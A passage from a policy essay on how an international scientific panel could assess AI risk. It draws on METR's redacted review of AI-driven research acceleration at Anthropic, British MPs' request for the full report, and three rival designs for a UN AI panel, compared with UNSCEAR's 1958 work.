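Staff surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

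The delegates' best source would be METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

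METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The table converts the main estimate and its alternatives into months of progress at the old pace. The last column is only an illustration, because it applies the 80 per cent to every row, which METR did not do.

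| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of old progress in one year | Extra months due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 13 | 1 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 | 4 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 | 9 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 35 | 18 |

AI's contribution could range from one month a year to a year and a half, depending on how analysts treat the scores. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Physicists rarely have such disputes about radiation doses measured in grays.

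The 80 per cent figure is also an inference in UNSCEAR's sense, because METR could not observe the same company working without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

At this point the delegates would want to see the evidence, but they could not, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A table in its report lists what it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details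 of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The missing material might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. But the delegates could not judge this for themselves. Bot Mutiny also notes that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

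The delegates could ask Anthropic for the full report, as British MPs have done. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, requested an unredacted copy on 27 November 2026. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not prevent the company from sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

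Anthropic works closely with Britain's AI Security Institute but still turned down a British parliamentary committee's first request. Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to refuse a body with Chinese delegates. The American government might be able to compel the company to answer, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it. If the government compelled an answer, the American delegate might know it but be unable to tell the other fourteen delegates, much as Soviet officials knew about Mayak while UNSCEAR did not.

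METR's work also covers only one company. The fifteen states would need comparable assessments of other American developers and of Chinese ones, and the Chinese government would have to allow the latter. The body would lack permission for this work, but the work would take little labour. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks, so five more companies would take less than three person-years.

The delegates could probably still agree on a few sentences. They might state that one leading American developer appears to be improving its models faster than before on tasks with clear answers, by a factor that may lie between 1.1 and 2.9, and that AI is probably a main cause. That range is much narrower than the fortyfold range for genetic harm in the 1958 working paper, which still proved useful. But the delegates in 1958 could follow every step of the calculation and change the assumptions, whereas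 here they would be endorsing METR's judgement without having seen most of its best evidence.

As one remedy, each government's institute could examine its own country's companies by an agreed method and report only the resulting factor. Foreign delegates would not see a company's data, so they could not check the figure, at least at first. If each company also deposited its internal test scores with an intermediary, outsiders could repeat the tests when the model came out and see whether the company had reported honestly. This check would come months late and would not cover models that the company never released, but it would give a company that expected to release a model some reason not to cheat.

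### Three rival designs

Pouget and colleagues think no single body can both satisfy governments and keep up with the science, so they propose two. To win political acceptance, the UN would produce broad reports over several years, with governments taking part throughout and approving the summaries, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would supply technical depth in a separate report, written at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI. Its host might be the network of AI institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies.

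One strength of the plan is that negotiating a text can itself persuade governments, as UNSCEAR's experience in 1958 suggests. Its main weakness is the UN half. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and a government that dislikes a finding can delay or soften the summary. The United States opposes global AI governance, and line-by-line approval would give it many chances to do this. Governments may also reject the results of a large international effort. Velasco and colleagues cite an assessment of agriculture by more than 400 experts, which the United States, Canada and Australia rejected in 2008. Pouget and colleagues concede that an IPCC for AI may be too ambitious. The UN has since chosen an independent panel with annual reports, nearly the opposite of what they recommended for the UN.

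*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a single body meant to combine both functions. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report, supported by four working groups that would provide reports and updates every six months. A council of 40 elected states would then review the text. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording or approving the report would take a two-thirds vote. Companies would have their own advisory council, which could add a footnote if its members were unanimous.

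Adopting the report would take two-thirds of the 40 votes, or 27, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. This removes the veto that slows consensus bodies, and the footnotes resemble the one in which UNSCEAR printed the Soviet text of 1958. But the same rule would let 27 states rewrite a scientific finding against the experts' advice, possibly without the vote of any country that builds advanced AI. The council could also adopt a report that the United States or China had voted against, whereas UNSCEAR's reports mattered in the Cold War because both superpowers had accepted the numbers. Morse and colleagues might reply that a report with an American or Chinese footnote is better than none. That is true if the dissent concerns a sentence or two, as in 1958, but much less so if it concerns the main finding. Their advisory council might also do little to obtain data, because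 companies could attend every meeting and still withhold the data that matters.

The case for full independence is that scientists can work faster and speak more freely when no government has to agree. They can publish forecasts and rough probabilities, which governments would dispute line by line. Velasco and colleagues support the UN's choice because members outside policymaking can diagnose a problem without prescribing a remedy. Velasco is not a detached observer, as the head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat. The Secretary-General also promoted the panel mainly on its independence, calling it the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind, IISD reported.

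The panel's speed has been an advantage, since it finished its first report within four months. But because the panel is independent of governments, no government has to defend its findings or help it obtain evidence. Independent scientists still depend on companies for the most important data, and they have less power to demand it than Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee and has not yet seen the full report.
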